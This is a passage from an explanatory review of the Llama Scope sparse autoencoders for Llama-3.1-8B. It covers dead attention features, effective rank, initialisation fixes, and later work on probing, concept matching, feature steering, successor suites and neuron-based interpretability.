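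But Leask and colleagues also found that many features in the wider SAEs were combinations of simpler ones. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, for example, a small SAE could learn six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could learn all nine combinations and use only one, which is sparser but adds no information. To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns.

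A Brexit feature could easily be a combination of this kind. A simple test would be to add it to the matching 8x SAE and measure the error on texts about Brexit. Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a complete list of basic features, and they recommend trying several widths on the task at hand, which for Llama Scope means trying both of its widths.

### Dead features in the attention autoencoders

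In the paper, He and colleagues wrote that dead features were rarely an issue. On the model card, whose current text dates from about February 2025, they later warned against the 32x attention SAEs. They added that they had also found many inactive attention features in GPT-2 small, as had Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia. They guessed, but were not certain, that attention outputs don't contain very many features, so a wider SAE has nothing left to split.

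Members of the team returned to the question in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025. They measured how many of the 4,096 available dimensions each kind of activation really uses. They collected 10 million activation vectors, subtracted the mean, and computed the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is then

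$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is 4,096 if the activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions and 1 if they vary in only one. If they vary in two directions with singular values in a ratio of 3 to 1, it is about 1.75.

Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Keeping only the top 39% of directions in the attention output at layer 15 preserved over 99% of its contribution to the model's performance, while the MLP output and the residual stream needed more than 95% of directions for the same result. Part of the cause is the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs, which compresses them into fewer dimensions. He and colleagues report many inactive features even when autoencoders are trained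 on the head outputs before that step, as in Gemma Scope.

Wang and colleagues then counted the dead features in Llama Scope's own 8x SAEs over a sample of 10 million tokens. The attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers had the lowest effective rank and the most dead features. Dead features are therefore a problem in the 8x SAEs as well as in the 32x SAEs that the model card advises against.

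They also trained new SAEs of the same width to see whether the pattern held at other sparsity levels. The last three columns give the share of dead features:

| Site | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, attention | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
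| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The attention sites do worse in every comparison within a layer, but effective rank can't fully explain this. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32 the share of dead features is 46% at one and 0.3% at the other. Raising L0 also helps a great deal at the attention sites, which is another reason to suspect that an L0 of 50 is too low.

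Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem starts with initialisation. A new SAE's features point in random directions, and attention outputs vary very little along many of those directions. A feature that points mostly along them gets low scores, so TopK doesn't select it and it never gets trained. Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, finds the directions in which the activations vary most, usually the top 768, and projects every decoder column onto them before training.

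For the attention output at layer 15, with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, this reduced the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. The reconstruction error fell by only 5%, so the revived half of the dictionary added fairly little accuracy. In a blind comparison of 50 features from each SAE, the revived SAE's features were about as interpretable as the ordinary one's, and eight from each had no discernible pattern.

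With a million features, the new initialisation alone left many dead. Adam's running average of past gradients goes out of date while a feature is inactive. When the feature next fires, the update can be far too large and permanently deactivate it. SparseAdam avoids this by updating a feature's weights and averages only when the feature is active. Together, the new initialisation and SparseAdam cut dead features from 87% to under 1%.

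These were all newly trained SAEs, and the released Llama Scope files are unchanged. Adding the new initialisation to the suite's original recipe would not have fixed it, because that recipe used K-annealing, and the initialisation failed when Wang and colleagues combined the two. Their experiments with JumpReLU suggest that it failed because features drift away from their initial directions while many features are active early in training.

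The cause of the dead features is still unknown. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation with low effective rank but haven't found the mechanism, which might involve the optimizer or competition between features. The success of the new initialisation shows that starting directions matter, but SparseAdam also helped without changing them. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests another possible cause. It reports dead-feature rates from under 5% to over 95% across language, vision, protein and genomic models, with high rates where a few dimensions have a large mean and little variance. Effective rank doesn't reflect a large mean, because Wang and colleagues subtract the mean before computing it. The 2026 study produced SAEs with no dead features for every language model it covered, but it used only one layer from the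 middle of each model, so it doesn't establish why features die in attention outputs.

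## How the suite has been used and what followed it

Anyone can download the autoencoders and load them with SAELens, an open-source Python library that gives SAEs from different laboratories a common interface. Neuronpedia's pages for individual features show the texts that activate each one most strongly. Other groups have had mixed results with the suite so far, and those results are better evidence of whether it is useful than reconstruction scores are.

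### Classifying text

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs improve probes, which are simple classifiers that work from a model's activations, for example to detect spam. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe built on them should need fewer training examples and be less affected by bad data.

The team collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, for tasks that included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT. For each text, they took the model's activation at the last token. Five ordinary methods used this activation directly: logistic regression, regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probe used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most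 between the two classes.

To find out what SAEs add, the team imagined a practitioner with a "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a method. For each dataset, the practitioner chooses the method that does best on validation data and then scores it on separate test data. The team compared the test scores with and without SAE probes in the quiver. Adding a method can lower the test score, because the practitioner may choose it after it does well on the validation data by luck.

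The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no average improvement when the team cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or deliberately mislabelled up to half of the training examples.

SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. Its score fell to 0.64 on sentences translated into French because it did not respond to the French phrase.

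Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, using a 128K SAE from Llama Scope at layer 16 with an average L0 of 55. SAE probes were again no better than ordinary probes under normal conditions, and adding them to the set of candidate probes didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. A few datasets showed gains that had not appeared with Gemma. The researchers didn't repeat the tests on altered texts.

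On Gemma, SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, while width hardly mattered. Llama Scope's low L0 may therefore have made its probes worse. But this is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the Gemma experiments used the SAEs with the highest L0 available and still showed no benefit.

An earlier Anthropic study had reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too, which showed that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

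The paper treats probing as one test among many and doesn't conclude that SAEs are useless. It accepts that SAEs might help with other tasks, or that a better-tuned SAE probe might win. It also points out that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give a probe only a small advantage. This seems right, because a probe can use its labelled examples to find the direction it needs. SAEs should be more valuable when there are no labels, or when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

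In the study, one Gemma feature led the team to notice that CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, labels many ungrammatical sentences as correct, but they later found the same errors with logistic regression.

### Matching concepts without labels

Llama Scope did better on a task with no labelled examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried to match items that mean the same thing in different formal systems. For example, one database might use "TrainStation" where another uses "RailwayStation", and two proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs) might use very different notation for the same theorem.

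The method first has the language model read each item in context. An SAE turns the activations at the item's tokens into feature values, which the method averages. It then gives rare features more weight, using a formula from text search:

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items and $n_i$ is the number on which feature $i$ is active. Among 1,000 items, a feature active on 9 gets six to seven times the weight of one active on 499, and a feature active on all of them gets no weight. The method then ranks the possible matches by the cosine similarity of their weighted feature values.

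For Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues used the 128K SAE at layer 15. It beat the model's raw activations on 13 of 14 measures. A stronger baseline removes what the raw activations have in common by subtracting their mean and main direction of variation. The SAE matched or beat this baseline on 10 of the 14 measures. The table gives some of the results as mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

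| Task | Raw activations | Common part removed | SAE features, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.603 | 0.699 | 0.906 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.646 | 0.637 | 0.787 |
| Conference terms, Chinese to English | 0.659 | 0.779 | 0.787 |
| Anatomy terms, mouse to human | 0.800 | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.451 | 0.447 | 0.442 |

The SAE helped most when the same mathematics was written very differently in two systems. It helped little with program code, where different languages often share variable names and simple word matching works well.

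The weighting is essential. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, unweighted SAE features did worse than raw activations on most measures. The learned features matter too, since random directions with the same weighting did worse than weighted SAE features on every task. The weighting may help by removing a few features that are active on almost everything. There is no obvious way to do this with raw activations, because each number mixes many concepts.

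An SAE may still not be the best tool for this task. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained specifically for retrieval, beat the Gemma version on eight rows of the comparison, mainly in formal mathematics, though Yang and colleagues suggest it may have memorised some of those theorems. The SAE method needs no matched pairs for training, and it can show which features produced a match.

### What features do inside Llama

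Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied features through their weights, whereas most feature labels describe the texts that activate a feature. They used Llama Scope's 32K SAEs and SAEs for two Gemma models. They compared each feature's encoder row with the vectors that Llama uses to represent input tokens, to find the tokens that would activate the feature. They also compared each decoder column with the vectors that Llama uses to score possible next tokens, to find the tokens that the feature makes more likely. They counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens were similar to one another and stood out clearly from the rest.

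In Llama, the two comparisons identified features at opposite ends of the model. Many features in the earliest layers responded to particular input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The share of features that promoted a coherent group of output tokens was near zero at the start and rose to over 50% in the last layer. These percentages depend on the cut-offs, but the overall pattern hardly changed when Liu and Deng varied them.

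They then removed individual features to check whether they had the predicted effects. At eight layers from 16 to 30, they tested up to 100 semantic features on texts that strongly activated them. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same token and had a decoder column of similar length. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 1.2 at layer 16 and 4.6 at layer 30, compared with about 0.1 for the non-semantic feature. If the other tokens' scores stayed the same, a drop of 1.2 would divide the token's odds by about 3.3.

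This comparison favours the semantic feature because the test token was chosen to suit it. But removing semantic features also changed the model's predictions across the whole vocabulary much more, so the choice of token can't be the only explanation.

The study also found that a feature's encoder and decoder directions are much less alike in Llama Scope than in Gemma Scope. The two directions started out identical in L7R-32x, so training can apparently move them far apart. A researcher who looks only at decoder columns will therefore miss much of what early features do.

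### Recovering lost facts and steering

Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, used features to study why teaching a model new facts can make it forget old ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and two other models on equal-sized question-and-answer sets in which the share of facts unknown to the original model ranged from 0% to 100%. After long training, the Llama version trained only on known facts answered 33.3% of the evaluation questions correctly, compared with 17.8% for the version trained only on unknown facts.

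One study used a 32K SAE from the middle of Llama to look for features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. It then steered the worst model by adding or subtracting a feature's decoder direction while the model ran. The best single feature raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, closing about 39% of the gap with the model trained on known facts. That model also got about 78% of the newly correct answers right. Steering with features that showed no trend mostly reduced accuracy.

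This is good evidence that some of the lost facts were still in the model, but weaker evidence about how the model lost access to them. The gain came from lowering the best feature further, even though it had already become less active as the share of unknown facts rose. Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that steering does not return the model to its earlier internal state, and that they haven't shown these features to be the mechanism of forgetting. The main comparisons also used only SAE features or combinations of them, so it is unclear whether directions found without an SAE would have worked as well.

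Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) had less success using Llama Scope to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, responds to AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had steered models less well than simple methods such as prompting. They chose and labelled features using tagged posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. On Gemma 2 9B, this brought SAE steering close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though prompting was still better. The same approach did not steer the Llama model well.

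Jørgensen and Hansen give no reason for the failure. The SAEs were trained on the base model, which may have contributed, although they reconstruct the Instruct model's activations reasonably well. The steering values may also have been too large. The Gemma experiments set features to values between 100 and 575, which would overwhelm Llama's activation vectors, whose average length is only about 6 at layer 7. It is unclear whether the Llama run used values in that range. Dimakopoulos and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the steering strength relative to the average activation length.

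### Later suites and methods

Llama Scope covers one base model, Llama-3.1-8B. One of its successors is the OpenMOSS team's Llama Scope R1, whose SAEs are also on Neuronpedia and were trained for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the output of its reasoning model R1, so it writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. Researchers can use the new SAEs to look for features related to reasoning behaviours such as checking a step or changing approach, which the base model would seldom show.

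The team also changed how it handles attention. An SAE on the attention output describes what an attention layer wrote, but not which earlier tokens the information came from. In April 2025 the team introduced Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces the attention layer itself with many very simple attention heads, only a few of which are active for each token. Each head has its own attention pattern, so a researcher can see what information it moves and from which tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team found Lorsa heads that specialise in arithmetic.

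In February 2026, the team combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. Llama Scope's transcoders replace only the MLPs, so anyone tracing a computation through them has to take the attention patterns as given. A complete replacement model has sparse substitutes for both the attention and the MLP in every layer, so it can help explain why a token attends to particular tokens.

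The other successors came from large companies. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs trained on the chat versions of the models, whereas Llama Scope covers only the base model. It also has cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers, so researchers don't have to follow the same feature through many separate dictionaries.

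Alibaba's Qwen-Scope followed in May 2026 and covers seven Qwen models. Neuronpedia's entry for one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, includes a residual-stream SAE with 64K features at layer 15. Qwen-Scope's SAEs have a K of 50 or 100, and the concern about Llama Scope's low L0 should apply less to those with a K of 100.

### The case for studying neurons directly

All these projects assume that a model's own neurons are a poor starting point for interpretation. Goodfire, an interpretability company that had released an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, challenged this in November 2026 with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can study MLP neurons directly, without first training a dictionary.

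Their experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts and only a few run for each token. The team first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions at any moment depend mostly on a small share of the neurons.

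Next, they traced which earlier components drove each neuron when it fired strongly and which later ones used its output, then grouped the cases by these connections. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Neurons looked hopeless to interpret in 2023 because they were judged by a different standard. A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated texts may be doing the same job in all of them.

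AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

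The 95% figure is modest evidence, since random text is usually easy to rule out. The 73% figure is stronger evidence, because it measures whether the description captures what the model uses. Both results are best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. It is unclear how far the findings apply to Llama-3.1-8B, which has no experts, because splitting a layer into experts may itself make neurons more specialised.

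Arora, Wu and colleagues share Goodfire's view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they compared neurons with SAE features as units for tracing how a model produces an answer. They found that circuits made of neurons could be just as small and faithful to the model's behaviour. Neurons also need no additional training and leave no reconstruction error to explain.

Jørgensen and Hansen cite contrary evidence from a 2025 comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues, which found that SAE features were more likely than neurons to have a single meaning. The comparison came out before Goodfire's study, so it doesn't address the argument that a neuron's role matters more than the variety of texts that activate it. A fair test would use the same agents, descriptions and removal experiments for neurons and SAE features from the same model.

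Even if neurons did better on that test, they could not directly replace everything in Llama Scope. They are the most direct alternative to the MLP SAEs and transcoders, which make up half of the suite, but the residual stream and the attention outputs have no neurons of their own. Someone who wants to know what information is present at layer 15, rather than which MLP neurons put it there, would still need a dictionary, a probe or some other way of choosing directions.
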